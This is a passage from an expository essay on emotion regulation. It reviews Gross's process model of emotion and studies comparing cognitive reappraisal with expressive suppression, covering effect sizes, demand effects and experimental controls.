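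The model divides an emotion into four steps. A person is in a situation, attends to some part of it, appraises what that part means, and responds with feelings, behaviour and bodily changes. The response starts as a set of tendencies, which the person may or may not act on. For example, someone who is afraid tends to run away, but may whistle instead.

A person can intervene at any of these steps, and in two ways at the situation, since she can choose a situation or alter the one she is in. That makes five families of strategy. Gross illustrates them with a student who has a big exam the next day:

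| Step | Family | What the student might do |
|---|---|---|
| Situation | Situation selection | Have dinner with a funny friend instead of joining nervous classmates at a study session |
| Situation | Situation modification | Tell the friend she would rather not talk about the exam |
| Attention | Attentional deployment | Count the ceiling tiles when the conversation turns upsetting |
| Appraisal | Cognitive change | Remind herself that it is only a test, not a measure of her worth |
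| Response | Response modulation | Hide her embarrassment after failing |

Reappraisal is a kind of cognitive change, as are denial and comparing oneself with someone worse off. Expressive suppression is a form of response modulation.

Gross calls the first four families antecedent-focused, because they act before the response is fully under way, and calls the last one response-focused. He predicted from this division that a person who changes her appraisal in time should have a weaker response altogether, with less feeling, expression and bodily arousal. A person who waits until the emotion is under way and then hides it should still have the feeling, and the effort of hiding it might even increase her bodily arousal.

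Gross first tested the prediction in the experiment with the disgusting film, which showed doctors amputating an arm. Participants who reappraised reported less disgust than those who simply watched, while those who suppressed felt as much disgust as the watchers and became more physically aroused. Gross had predicted these results. But under his model, reappraisers should also have been physically calmer than the watchers, and they were not.

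Gross suggested that a film this disgusting may need hardly any interpretation to produce a reaction, which would leave reappraisal little to change. In support, he cited a 1997 experiment by the psychologist Gerhard Stemmler in which an experimenter insulted the participants and reappraisal did reduce their bodily response. The explanation is plausible, because a person's reaction to an insult depends on its meaning far more than their reaction to a severed arm does. But it also makes the prediction harder to refute, since a defender of the model can describe any film where reappraisal fails to reduce the bodily response as too disgusting for thought to matter.

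The experiment has another weakness as a test of timing: reappraisal and suppression differ in their goals as well as in when they act. Gross asked the reappraisal group to feel nothing and the suppression group to hide what they felt. If reappraisers feel better afterwards, that may be because they were trying to. A cleaner test would have people use the same strategy at different moments.

### The cycles of 2015

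Gross acknowledged that his model runs in one direction, from situation to response, although an emotional response often changes the situation that caused it. He also acknowledged that the model does not explain how each strategy works. His extended model, published in 2015, deals with the first problem and begins to address the second.

The basic unit of the extended model is a cycle with four parts. It starts with a state of the world, which may be outside the person or inside her. She perceives that state, values it by comparing what she perceives with what she wants, and then acts, or feels an urge to act, in a way that might close the gap. *Study on the Progress of Neural Mechanism of Positive Emotions* pairs these parts one to one with the older model's situation, attention, appraisal and response. The extended model adds that the action changes the world, so the next cycle starts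 from a different state. *Controlling unwanted memories* mentions crying and yelling, either of which creates a new emotional situation.

The woman with the phone perceives the silence, judges that it falls far short of the closeness she wants, and feels an urge to write again. If she sends three more messages and still gets no reply, she will perceive a silence after four messages, which is harder to explain away than a silence after one.

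According to Ochsner and Gross (2014), emotions arise when people evaluate a stimulus, and emotion regulation arises when they evaluate the emotion itself. This second kind of evaluation cycle has several stages.

1. **Identification.** She notices that she is hurt and decides whether to do anything about it. She might decide not to, for instance because she thinks the hurt is telling her something true.
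2. **Selection.** She chooses a general strategy, such as reappraising or doing the crossword.
3. **Implementation.** She turns the strategy into a particular thought. "Reappraise" becomes "she started a new job on Monday".
4. **Monitoring.** She checks whether it is helping, and carries on, switches or stops.

*Monitoring in emotion regulation* opens with a driver stuck in traffic and getting angry. He tells himself that traffic jams often look worse than they are, notices that this isn't working, and turns on the radio. In the 1998 model, these are strategies from two different families. The extended model also accounts for why he switched.

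A person can go wrong at any stage. The woman may not notice that she is upset, may pick the crossword when she ought to ring her friend, may be unable to think of another explanation she believes, or may keep arguing with herself long after it has stopped helping. Therapists can use the stages to work out which of these problems a patient has. *REMOTION Blended Transdiagnostic Intervention for Symptom Reduction and Improvement of Emotion Regulation* describes a treatment that uses the stages as its framework.

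In the picture task, the experimenter decides that the participant should regulate her emotions and which strategy she should use, and the trial ends before she has much to monitor. Reappraisal success therefore measures how well she implements the strategy.

The extended model also gives goals a larger role, which is a change in Gross's view. In 1998 he discussed Charles Carver and Michael Scheier's theory that an emotion reflects how fast a person is closing the gap between a goal and reality. He thought the theory was a poor basis for studying emotion regulation because it treats regulation as only a by-product of pursuing something else. *Flourishing and integrative emotion regulation* recounts that his later versions of the model draw explicitly on similar control theories. Appraisal is now a comparison between a situation and the goals a person is pursuing at the time.

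### What changes inside an appraisal

If an appraisal is a comparison between a person's construal, or mental picture of the situation, and her goals, she can alter the result by changing either one. *Reappraising Reappraisal* (Uusberg, Taxer and colleagues, 2019) builds on this idea. In reconstrual, she changes the construal; in repurposing, she keeps it and compares it with different goals. Gross had described a case of repurposing in 1998 without naming it, in which someone fails at one goal and comes to see the same result as a success, or at least as unimportant, for another goal.

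Psychologists describe the outcome of the comparison along several appraisal dimensions, not just as "good" or "bad". Relevance is how much the situation bears on the person's goals, and congruence is how well it fits them. Certainty is how sure the person is about what is happening, controllability is how much they could do about it, and accountability is who is responsible.

Here are invented scores for the woman with the phone, from 0 to 10. A congruence of 0 means the situation goes completely against her goals, and 10 means it serves them perfectly.

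| Dimension | "She doesn't like me any more" | "She is busy with her new job" | "What I need tonight is some peace" | "In a year I will hardly remember this" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 9 | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| Congruence | 1 | 5 | 6 | 2 |
| Certainty | 8 | 5 | 8 | 8 |
| Controllability | 2 | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| Friend's accountability | 9 | 3 | 9 | 8 |

With five dimensions, an appraisal is a point in a five-dimensional space. Uusberg and colleagues describe a reappraisal as a vector from one point to another, which equals the new scores minus the old ones. When the woman decides that her friend is busy, her appraisal moves by (−2, +4, −3, +2, −6). This is reconstrual, because she wants the same friendship as before but now thinks her friend has too much to do and is hardly to blame.

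When she decides that she needs peace tonight, her appraisal changes by (−6, +5, 0, +5, 0), which is an example of repurposing. The scores for certainty and accountability don't change, because she still believes that her friend no longer likes her and still holds her friend responsible. But she now judges the evening by her wish for quiet instead of by the friendship, so the silent phone is quite welcome.

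Either thought might lower her hurt from 7 to 4, in which case her rating of negative feeling would be the same for both. But her behavior would differ when the two women met the next day. After the reconstrual she would ask how the job was going, while after the repurposing she might well be cold.

A later version of the account adds two more distinctions. The first is between loosening a person's commitment to her first appraisal and committing her to a new one. "I don't know why she hasn't answered" only loosens, while "she is busy" commits. The response in the thought record mostly loosened, which requires less evidence. The second is between thoughts about the event and thoughts about one's own mind. Seneca's soldier reconstrues his own reaction when he tells himself that his pale face is a jolt and not yet fear. Each kind of thought can change the construal or the goals, by loosening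 or committing, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 types of reappraisal.

*Unpacking Reappraisal*, a preprint, tests whether shifts on particular appraisal dimensions are associated with specific changes in feeling. In an online study, 510 people read four illustrated stories, written to make them feel good or bad and either stirred up or subdued. They rated their feelings and their appraisals of each story, reappraised it, and rated both again. Shifts in congruence were associated with changes in how good or bad they felt, while shifts in relevance and controllability were associated with changes in how stirred up they felt.

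If that pattern held for the woman, thinking of the new job would mainly make the evening less unpleasant, because it raises congruence by four points. Thinking about next year raises congruence by only one point but cuts relevance by five, so it should leave her calmer but still rather sad.

The study can't show that the shifts in appraisal caused the changes in feeling, since the better feeling may have come first. Some of the shifts also appeared in only one story. In a smaller online experiment, *Appraisal Shifts and the Efficacy of Reappraisal to Increase Positive Emotions*, 165 people reappraised pictures to feel more positive, and their ratings changed on every appraisal dimension measured. Reappraisal may change all of these appraisals at once, or people who feel better may answer any question more positively. If the second explanation is right, the ratings are weaker evidence of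 how reappraisal works than they seem.

### Reinterpretation and distancing

Reinterpretation fits easily into this account because it is reconstrual of the event itself. Distancing is harder to classify. In the last column of the table, the woman still believes her original story about her friend, but the event seems further away and matters less to her. This could be reconstrual, because her picture of the situation now includes next year. It could equally be repurposing, because she now judges the evening against the concerns of her whole life instead of tonight's wish for an answer. The two categories sort changes in appraisal, and a change of standpoint may well alter both construal and goals.

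Distancing also involves more than one operation. *Emotional Appraisal, Psychological Distance and Construal Level* (2023) distinguishes how far away an event seems from how abstractly a person thinks about it. The distance may be in space or time, between people, or between the real and the merely possible. People tend to think about distant things more abstractly, but distance and abstraction can vary separately and may affect emotion differently. For example, the woman could think "everyone leaves me in the end", which is very abstract but puts no distance between her and the evening.

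Reinterpretation and distancing should also fail under different conditions. If the woman learns that her friend spent the evening at a party, she can no longer tell herself "she is busy with her new job", and the hurt may come back worse. She can still think "In a year I will hardly remember this", because that doesn't depend on what her friend was doing. But it gives her no reason to think better of her friend, and if she takes the same view of everything, she may stop caring about things that deserve it. Koriat and colleagues raised this concern, pointing out that detachment had made it easier for many Germans to tolerate what they knew of the Nazi persecution of the Jews. Gross similarly observes that strategies that dampen negative emotion can help a surgeon operate but can also help a soldier stop seeing an enemy as human.

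### Are having an emotion and regulating it the same process?

Gross's model is based on the assumption that a person first has an emotion and then regulates it. Gross and Barrett (2011) conclude in *Emotion Generation and Emotion Regulation* that whether this assumption holds depends on what one thinks an emotion is.

Some theorists draw a clear line between generating an emotion and regulating it. They think fear and anger each have their own mechanism in the brain, and that regulation is a separate process that restrains the mechanism or blocks its output. Psychological constructionists think there are no such mechanisms. In their view, the mind continually makes emotions from ingredients it also uses for everything else, chiefly sensations from the body and the knowledge that gives them meaning. The processes that produce an emotion keep running and may change it a minute later, so constructionists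 consider the line between generation and regulation arbitrary.

The account of reconstrual makes this objection more pressing. Suppose that at ten o'clock the friend writes, "Sorry, chaotic first week." The woman's appraisal moves from the first column of the table to the second, and her hurt fades. We would say that she has learned something, not that she has regulated her emotion. Yet if she had thought of the new job by herself an hour earlier, her appraisal might have changed in exactly the same way.

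One reply comes from Gross and Barrett, who suggest that the distinction may lie in a sense of agency, because people experience regulation as something they do. This preserves the distinction for deliberate reframing, but it doesn't fit well with Gross's own definition of emotion regulation, which also covers automatic and unconscious processes.

A better reply is that the extended model distinguishes the two by their targets. When the friend's message arrives, the woman is valuing the state of the friendship. When she looks for a kinder explanation because she is tired of being hurt, she is valuing her own hurt. This distinction holds even if the same mechanism shifts her appraisal in both cases. Scanning studies would be needed to test whether the brain also separates the two.

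If regulation differs from ordinary learning only in its target, a researcher who records a person's appraisal before and after can't tell whether the person reframed the event or just learned something new about it. The researcher also needs evidence that the person was trying to change how they felt. In the laboratory, the instruction to reappraise provides that evidence if participants follow it. In daily life, the person's own report is usually the only evidence.

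### How early is "early"?

The psychologists Gal Sheppes and Nachshon Meiran objected to the model's claim about timing. Gross classes reappraisal as an early strategy, but people often don't look for a new interpretation until the old one has upset them. The woman, for example, has been hurt since the afternoon, hours before she thinks of the new job.

In experiments published in 2007 and 2008, Sheppes and Meiran had people watch sad films and begin regulating their emotions only after the sadness had built up. Starting late made reappraisal less effective, while distraction still worked. Late reappraisal also used up self-control, leaving people with less for another task, even though the model classes reappraisal as an "early" strategy. Distraction may work better late because it lets people turn away from the sad material, while reappraisal requires them to keep thinking about it and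 override an interpretation they have already formed.

A defender of the model can answer that "early" refers to a place in the sequence, where appraisal comes before response, and not to elapsed time. In the extended model the sequence repeats, so a person who reframes in the fiftieth cycle still acts before the response of the fifty-first. Gross had already acknowledged in 1998 that responses feed back into new situations and that people may regulate at several points at once.

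This answer justifies classifying reappraisal as early, but it doesn't support the prediction that reappraisal should take little effort. The original reasoning was that reappraisal stops a response before it develops, which depends on when the reappraisal actually happens. If every reappraisal is early by definition, whenever it happens, then being early can't explain why it should take little effort.

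The claim is easier to defend if it is only about reappraisal: the sooner a person reframes, the less effort it takes and the better it works. Lazarus and Alfert's finding that a denying commentary helped more before the film than during it is consistent with this, subject to the doubts about that experiment. But this version no longer ranks reappraisal above suppression in every case. Hiding mild annoyance as soon as it appears may well take less effort than trying to reframe fury that has lasted an hour.

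## How much does reframing change what people say they feel?

When researchers compare people who reappraise with people who don't, the reappraisers report feeling less bad by a little under half a standard deviation on average. Many laboratories report effects two or three times as large, partly because they test the same people in both conditions and partly because of how they calculate the effect size.

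### Pooling the experiments

In an early attempt to combine the evidence, *On the relative effectiveness of affect regulation strategies*, Hemenover and Augustine (2009) put the effect of reappraisal at 0.65 and that of distraction at 0.46. Webb, Miles and Sheeran (2012) gathered 306 experimental comparisons in *Dealing with feeling* and found a smaller effect of reappraisal, 0.45 for reported feeling alone (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.56). With an effect of that size, a randomly chosen reappraiser would report a better result than a randomly chosen control participant about 62 times in 100, compared with 50 if reappraisal had no effect.

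They also sorted the experiments by what the instructions asked people to do. These figures combine reports, behaviour and bodily measures, and a positive number means that the emotion changed in the intended direction:

| What participants had to do | Effect size d |
|---|---|
| Take another perspective, such as a detached observer's (distancing) | 0.45 |
| Reinterpret the event | 0.36 |
| Distract themselves | 0.27 |
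| Reinterpret their own emotional response | 0.23 |
| Try not to feel the emotion | −0.04 |
| Concentrate on their feelings or on what caused them | −0.26 |

On measures of reported feeling alone, reinterpreting the event had an effect of 0.38. Distancing had a slightly larger effect, but this is a weak reason to prefer it, because the two figures come largely from different experiments with different material.

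Control groups also vary between studies. Some researchers gave them no instructions or asked them to respond naturally, while others told them to keep up the emotion or even strengthen it. Reappraisal will look more effective in the second kind of study, because the control group is trying to feel upset.

### One drop in ratings, several effect sizes

In *Rethinking Feelings*, a drop of 1.58 points gave an effect size (d) of roughly 4.5, ten times the pooled estimate. Much of that gap comes from the choice of standard deviation, which a larger experiment illustrates. In *Trait Intolerance of Uncertainty Is Associated with Decreased Reappraisal Capacity*, 400 people rated unpleasant pictures after simply looking at them and after reappraising them. Their average rating fell from 3.07 to 2.60, a drop of 0.46 before rounding. Dividing the drop by the standard deviation of the ratings, about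 0.8, gives a d of 0.56. The drop varied less from person to person, so using its standard deviation of about 0.58 instead raises d to 0.79.

The second number is larger because some people rate everything as more negative than others do. Someone who gives high ratings when looking tends to give high ratings when reappraising too, and subtracting one from the other removes that difference. If both conditions have about the same spread and their ratings correlate at r, then

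d (from the spread of changes) = d (from the spread of ratings) / √(2(1 − r))

Here r is about 0.75, so the ordinary d of 0.56 is divided by 0.71. With an r of 0.9, the same drop in ratings would give a d of 1.25.

Some published effect sizes are even larger because of the formula used to calculate them. *The Role of Cognitive Control in Older Adult Cognitive Reappraisal* reports a d of 2.44 for distancing in 41 people, which matches the result of a formula meant for two separate groups. A formula based on how much the change varied from person to person gives about 1.20 for the same test result.

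Studies that test each person in both conditions need far fewer participants than studies that compare separate groups. A researcher needs about 160 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.45 standard deviations between separate groups. If each person does both conditions and the average change is 0.79 times the standard deviation of those changes, about 15 people are enough for the same chance.

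Arithmetic probably doesn't explain the whole difference. In *Social good reappraisal as a novel and effective emotion regulation strategy*, 104 people who practised distancing lowered their ratings from 5.89 to 3.65. Even when divided by the ordinary spread of ratings, that drop gives a d of about 1.45, three times the pooled estimate. A person who switches between "look" and "reappraise" all session, unlike someone assigned to only one of them, can see that the researcher is interested in the contrast and may rate each picture with the other condition in mind.

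### What single trials add

Averages also hide variation from one picture to the next. Abraham, Andrews, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Re-analysis of picture-based cognitive reappraisal experiments*, analyzed individual trials from 27 experiments. They simulated studies with 5 to 500 participants and up to 36 trials to help other researchers decide how many of each they need. They used experiments they had access to, many of which team member Kateri McRae had worked on, so the collection isn't a representative sample of the field.

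Negative ratings fell slightly over a session, whether people were just looking at the pictures or regulating their response. This fits better with people getting used to unpleasant pictures than with their getting better at reappraisal. Studies that always put the reappraisal trials last will therefore overstate their effect, which is a good reason to mix the two kinds of trial.

The team also found a small carry-over effect. People rated a picture as slightly more negative if the one before it had been unpleasant, but less so if they had reappraised that earlier picture. Eagerness to please the researchers doesn't easily explain this, since nobody had asked participants to rate the next picture less negatively after a reappraisal. But the effect may come from how people use the rating scale, since a person who has just given a 3 may be more inclined to give another 3, whatever she feels.

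### An experiment in 87 countries

The largest test with separate groups ran online from May to October 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic. The Psychological Science Accelerator, a network of laboratories that run studies together, published it in 2021 as *A multi-country test of brief reappraisal interventions on emotions*. A journal had accepted the plan before the team collected any data, so the researchers couldn't choose their hypotheses to suit the results. They collected 27,989 responses and, after exclusions, analysed data from 21,644 people from 87 countries and regions.

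The team randomly assigned people to four groups. Two groups learned to reappraise, one by reconstrual ("Scientists across the world are working hard to find treatment and vaccines") and one by repurposing, which here meant looking for something good in the situation. An active control group learned to reflect on thoughts and feelings as they came, and a passive control group responded naturally. After two practice photographs, everyone saw the same ten news photographs about the pandemic, each for at least ten seconds, and rated how negative and how positive each made them feel. They then rated their current mood and their feelings about the pandemic as a whole.

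Reappraisal helped on all these measures. The table shows the negative ratings, on scales from 1 to 5. Its last column divides the gap by the ordinary spread between participants.

| What people rated | Control groups | Reappraisal groups | Gap | Published d | Gap ÷ spread between people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The photographs | 3.24 | 2.74 | 0.50 | 0.39 | about 0.6 |
| Their current mood | 2.50 | 2.32 | 0.19 | 0.31 | about 0.2 |
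| The pandemic | 2.98 | 2.74 | 0.24 | 0.24 | about 0.2 |

Reappraisal changed people's reactions to the photographs much more than it changed their mood, which is clearer from the last column than from the published effect sizes. For the photographs, the team divided the effect by a spread that included how much each person's ratings varied from one photograph to another, which made d smaller. For mood, the team first adjusted for how people had felt at the start, which reduced the spread and made d larger.

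The improvement in mood was still worth having. People under full lockdown reported a mood about 0.15 points more negative than people under no lockdown, and a few minutes of reappraisal improved mood by about the same amount. But the team measured that improvement minutes after the training, whereas a lockdown lasted for weeks.

Reappraisal significantly reduced negative reactions to the photographs in 33 of the 37 countries and regions with more than 200 participants, and it did not significantly increase them in any. The researchers had expected reconstrual to reduce negative feelings more and repurposing to increase positive feelings more, but neither method was consistently better for either purpose. Participants may have mixed the two methods, since people who had learned only one reported using both more often than the control groups did.

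The study excluded about a quarter of the people in the two reappraisal groups and the active control group, mostly because they didn't finish, compared with a sixth of the passive control group. This could have biased the comparison if the people who left were those who found the exercise useless. The team repeated the analysis with everyone included and reached the same conclusions, although the answers people hadn't given were still missing.

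### Asking for an answer and then getting it

None of these numbers rules out a demand effect. Participants in *Emotion Regulation and Memory*, for example, were told that the researchers were interested in "people's ability to change the way they feel" and were asked to find a thought that would make each picture less upsetting.

Such instructions can affect a participant's rating even when she answers honestly. Feelings are often vague, and a person who isn't sure whether she feels a 4 or a 5 may choose the 4 because she has just done something that is supposed to help. *Prideful Apathy*, which draws on 101 interviews about the experience of doing emotion tasks in the laboratory, lists the constraints of that setting as one of six main themes.

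Ray et al. (2010) note that critics attributed the results of the early studies largely to such pressure. This criticism grew stronger when Gross found that people who reappraised reported less disgust, although their bodies reacted as much as before.

Some participants who report feeling better may really feel better, but because they wanted to rather than because they found a new interpretation. Tamir, Halperin and colleagues (2019), in *When there's a will, there's a way*, propose that the goal of feeling less bad can affect emotion separately from the strategy a person uses to pursue it. Comparing reappraisal with natural viewing can't separate the effects of the goal and the strategy, since only the reappraisal group has both. A fairer control group would be given the goal of feeling less bad but no strategy for reaching it.

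The closest thing to a control for demand in the 2012 meta-analysis is the group of experiments in which people tried not to feel the emotion. Those participants knew just as well what the researchers wanted, yet the average effect was about zero. This seems to me the best argument against attributing the whole effect to demand, although that average combines self-reports with other measures. The Accelerator's researchers make a weaker argument, that reappraisal generally works better than suppression under similar pressure. But the two instructions set different goals, so the pressure on the ratings isn't really similar.

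### How much can demand change an answer?

Researchers can measure demand by changing what participants believe about the hypothesis while keeping everything else the same. *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* combines 252 effects from 52 studies of this kind across many topics in psychology. On average, people shifted their responses towards the hypothesis by 0.21 standard deviations. The effects varied widely, and a new one would be expected to fall between 0.89 standard deviations towards the hypothesis and 0.46 against it.

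The comparison suggests that demand of ordinary strength could account for a good part of the 0.45 effect, and for all of an effect as small as the one on mood in the 87-country experiment. Subtracting 0.21 from 0.45 would not give the true effect of reappraisal, however, because most of the studies behind the 0.21 had nothing to do with reappraisal, and a direct request to feel less negative may influence people more than a hint about a hypothesis.

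People also differ in how far they go along with what a study expects. *The good-subject effect* (2008) reports that participants tended to confirm a hypothesis they knew about, depending partly on their attitude towards the experiment or the experimenter. Asking participants afterwards whether they had guessed the purpose may not reveal who had. But *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* (2025) found no evidence of such effects among 2,254 people, some of whom learned the hypothesis in advance. Those participants divided money, judged a moral dilemma or took part in an exercise about attitudes to groups. None of them had to rate a passing feeling, and such ratings are easier to influence.

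Experiments on posed facial expressions offer indirect evidence of how much people's expectations shape the emotions they report. In *Demand characteristics moderate, but do not fully account for, the effects*, students in the United States and Kenya posed happy, angry and neutral faces and reported their emotions. The researchers told some students that posing should influence their feelings and others that it should not. Across three experiments with 573 people, these expectations changed the size of the effect of posing but didn't fully explain it. The same may well be true of reappraisal, but the purpose of its instructions is more obvious than that of an instruction to move one's mouth.

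### Which controls help

Researchers often ask people to change their feelings in both directions. In *Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging Correlates of Cognitive Reappraisal of Negative Emotion*, 21 people rated pictures 0.68 points more negative when trying to feel worse and 0.56 points less negative when trying to feel better. This helps to rule out effort or distraction, since either would probably push ratings the same way under both instructions. It doesn't rule out demand effects, because a cooperative participant can raise her ratings as easily as she can lower them. Opposite instructions are more informative when researchers also record something harder to change at will, such as brain waves.

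In *The dynamics of pain reappraisal*, participants who tried to make pain feel worse by thinking about it differently reported more intense and more unpleasant pain, but their brain response increased in only one region. The researchers suspect that knowing the goal biased the ratings. This isn't proven, because the scans may have missed a real change, but the researchers also cite other studies in which people were less likely to report a change in feeling when they didn't know the goal.

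Hiding the goal is therefore a better control. One way to do this is to give people an interpretation without asking them to regulate their feelings. MacNamara et al. (2011) gave people a negative or neutral description before each picture, then showed the pictures again half an hour later without the descriptions and collected ratings. Participants then have no instruction to obey, though they may remember the descriptions and guess why they heard them. However, this method tests whether a ready-made interpretation changes feelings, not whether people can come up with their own.

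Researchers can also give people a task that doesn't mention feelings. Sheppes, Brady and Samson (2014), in *In (visual) search for a new distraction*, had 22 people look for small camouflaged letters in mildly unpleasant pictures. On a scale from 1 to 5, negative ratings averaged 2.61 when people simply looked, 2.16 when they reappraised and 2.07 when they searched for letters. So ratings can fall without a request to feel better. They also fell just as far when people had no new interpretation of the picture, so a drop in ratings doesn't by itself show that someone has reappraised.

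In a later experiment, Sheppes's team compared how people thought they should feel with how they reported feeling after regulating. The two differed, though they should have matched if participants were simply giving the answer they thought was expected. The team designed this check mainly for the letter search, so it provides less evidence about reappraisal.

*Exploring effects of response biases in affect induction procedures* (2023) describes a similar check on mood reports. Participants saw happy, sad or neutral images with matching music or sound, and half of them had to appraise each image actively. Both groups were equally good at guessing the intended mood, so if they had simply reported their guesses, the gap between the happy and sad conditions should have been the same in both groups. The gap was smaller among the active appraisers, which is evidence against pure guessing, although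 guessing could still have biased both groups' reports to a smaller degree.

In the 87-country experiment, the Accelerator's researchers tried to match expectations directly by telling the active control group, too, that its strategy could change how people feel. Its members later rated that strategy as nearly as effective as the reappraisers rated theirs (4.8 against 5.0 on a seven-point scale). But one of the group's example thoughts was about a loved one falling ill when there might be no ventilators left, which would not have suggested to anyone that they should feel better. The group rated the photographs slightly more negative than the passive group did. Each reappraisal group also did better than the passive group, so the main result doesn't depend on the active control group, but the comparison with the passive group doesn't control for demand. The researchers accept that they can't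 fully rule out demand, partly because they asked about effectiveness only after people had used the strategies.

The researchers also asked about things the training didn't target. Reappraisers were no less willing than others to wash their hands or stay at home, so they weren't giving rosier or more careless answers to everything. This is only mildly reassuring, since nothing in the instructions suggested that those answers should change. The smaller effect on mood than on responses to the photographs also fits both demand effects and real reappraisal. Demand effects should be strongest where the instructions apply most directly, and real reappraisal should be too, because people had practised on photographs and not on the rest of their lives.

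Self-reports have an advantage over other measures, however well controlled, because they describe the feeling the person wanted to change. If the woman with the phone says she no longer feels hurt, a racing heart doesn't show that she is wrong, since hearts race for many reasons. I think the evidence favours a real effect on feeling, but one that the usual picture task exaggerates. Nobody has measured the exaggeration well. Researchers could do so by borrowing the method of the facial-expression experiments, teaching everyone to reappraise but telling half of them that it isn't expected to work.

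## How does reappraisal differ from hiding an emotion?

Following Gross's model, psychologists often say that reappraisal changes the feeling, while suppression takes effort and changes only how the feeling is shown. The newest experiments, which are far larger than the ones behind this contrast, support some parts of it much better than others.

### The amputation film in detail

Most of the evidence for this contrast comes from Gross's 1998 experiment with the disgusting film. Three groups of 40 students first watched a film about burn victims without special instructions, and all three reacted alike. They then watched a 64-second close-up of surgeons amputating an arm. One group simply watched it, one reappraised it by concentrating on the technical side of the operation, and one tried to suppress any visible reaction. Four coders who didn't know which instructions each student had received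 scored video recordings of the students' faces and movements, while sensors recorded the students' bodily reactions.

| Average change during the film | Watched | Reappraised | Suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible disgust, as coders scored it | 2.30 | 0.82 | 0.35 |
| Strength of the pulse in a finger | −3.25 | −2.70 | −6.08 |
| Finger temperature (°F) | −0.19 | −0.49 | −1.13 |
| Skin conductance | 0.34 | 0.13 | 0.79 |

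Both strategies made students look less disgusted. The bodily measures reflect activity in the sympathetic nervous system, which prepares the body for action. As this activity increases, blood vessels in the fingers narrow, which weakens the pulse there and cools the skin, and sweat raises skin conductance. All three changes were larger in the suppressors than in the watchers, by about 0.6 standard deviations for the finger pulse. The reappraisers did not differ reliably from the watchers on any of the three measures.

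Students also rated their disgust from 0 to 8, along with 15 other emotions that Gross had added to make his main interest less obvious. Disgust rose about half a standard deviation less in the reappraisers than in the watchers. Suppressors differed from watchers by only about 0.18 standard deviations, which is the basis for the claim that suppression leaves the feeling unchanged.

That is weak evidence for such a general claim. With 40 people in each group, the 95% margin of error is about 0.44 standard deviations, and the experiment had only about a one-in-four chance of detecting a true reduction of 0.3 standard deviations. Gross compared each strategy with watching but reported no direct comparison of the two strategies on felt disgust. A clear result for one strategy and an unclear result for the other don't establish that the strategies differ.

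The experiment may have understated the benefit of reappraisal. Gross replaced seven students who had asked the experimenter to stop the film. Three were watchers, four were suppressors, and none were reappraisers. Replacing them probably made the watchers and suppressors look less upset on average than they otherwise would have.

Reappraisal also took some bodily effort, but it came early. During the minute when students heard their instructions, finger pulse weakened by 2.26 in those about to reappraise, by 4.13 in those about to suppress, and hardly at all (0.13) in those who would only watch. Once the film began, reappraisers and watchers had similar readings.

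The extra arousal during suppression seems to come from the effort of hiding an emotion, not just from keeping still. Gross's 2002 review describes an experiment in which he and Robert Levenson asked people to suppress their reactions to a neutral film. They did less lip-biting and yawning than people who simply watched, but their bodies reacted no more strongly. Sympathetic activity did rise when people hid sadness or amusement, and blood pressure rose when they hid embarrassment. Pooled results from many laboratories are a better guide to the size of these effects.

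### Does hiding a feeling leave it untouched?

Even the early research found exceptions. According to Gross's review, people who hid amusement or pride felt less of it, while people who hid disgust, sadness or embarrassment felt it as strongly as before. Gross had no firm explanation for the difference.

A brain-imaging experiment then found a reduction in negative emotion too. In *The Neural Bases of Emotion Regulation* (2008), Philippe Goldin, Kateri McRae and colleagues showed 17 women 15-second neutral and unpleasant films. The women watched some unpleasant films naturally, reappraised during others and hid their reactions during the rest. Both strategies lowered their ratings of negative feeling, and reappraisal lowered them more.

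Jones, Isaacowitz and Ayduk (2024), in *Conceal and Don't Feel as Much?*, looked for the same effect in larger samples. As Kara-Yakoubian (2024) reports in *Expressive suppression can effectively reduce negative emotions under specific conditions*, their first study reanalysed data from 163 people aged 18 to 88, who moved a slider to show how negative they felt while looking at unpleasant pictures. In separate blocks, they reappraised, suppressed, or tried to feel less negative in any way they liked. They felt least negative when reappraising, and less negative when suppressing than when choosing their own method.

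That last condition gave people the goal of feeling better but no particular strategy. Reappraisal still worked better than this, so its benefit here can't come from the goal alone. Suppression also worked better, which is harder to explain. People without a set strategy may have tried several methods and settled on none, or people given a definite instruction may have been more confident that they would feel better.

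The second study tested 234 undergraduates. The researchers rewrote the suppression instructions to avoid asking anyone to feel differently, and compared suppression with responding naturally. Suppression again lowered negative ratings, though less than reappraisal did. It worked about equally well for mildly, moderately and very unpleasant pictures, and the strategy used on one trial didn't affect the rating on the next. Participants still switched between strategies, so they could have guessed that any instruction to do something should help.

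Results are more modest when each person uses only one strategy and so can't compare the two. Greenaway, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Do Expressive Suppression and Cognitive Reappraisal Affect Memory?*, ran four experiments with roughly 1,200 people each, mainly to study memory, but they also asked how people felt after the task. In the experiment on distancing from unpleasant pictures, negative feeling averaged 2.61 in the control group, 2.46 in the suppression group and 2.30 in the reappraisal group, adjusted for how people had felt beforehand. All three averages differed reliably. Suppression had about half the effect of reappraisal, and both effects were small.

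In another of the experiments, the reappraisal group reinterpreted unpleasant pictures instead of distancing themselves from them. The averages were 2.46 for the control group, 2.32 for suppression and 2.29 for reappraisal, and these differences could be due to chance. With pleasant pictures, both suppression and distancing reduced positive feeling by about a fifth of a standard deviation. This fits the older finding that hiding a pleasant emotion weakens it.

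Suppression might reduce a feeling for several reasons. Monitoring one's own expression takes attention away from the picture, as searching for hidden letters does. Feedback from the face may contribute to the emotion, so hiding the expression could weaken it. Suppressors may also do more than the instruction asks. In Gross's experiment, they reported trying harder than the watchers to feel nothing.

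Greenaway and colleagues found a similar overlap, but only when reappraisal meant distancing. The distancing group scored well above the control group on a question about hiding their expressions (4.63 against 3.06), and the suppression group scored higher than the control group on having reappraised (4.41 against 3.68). The strategies hardly overlapped in the experiment where people reinterpreted unpleasant pictures. There, the reappraisal group scored 3.54 on hiding their expressions, against 3.29 for the control group, and the suppression group scored 3.40 on having reappraised, against 3.42. Gross had asked his reappraisal group to be "detached and unemotional", so the strategies used by his reappraisal and suppression groups may also have overlapped.

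### Early and late responses in the brain

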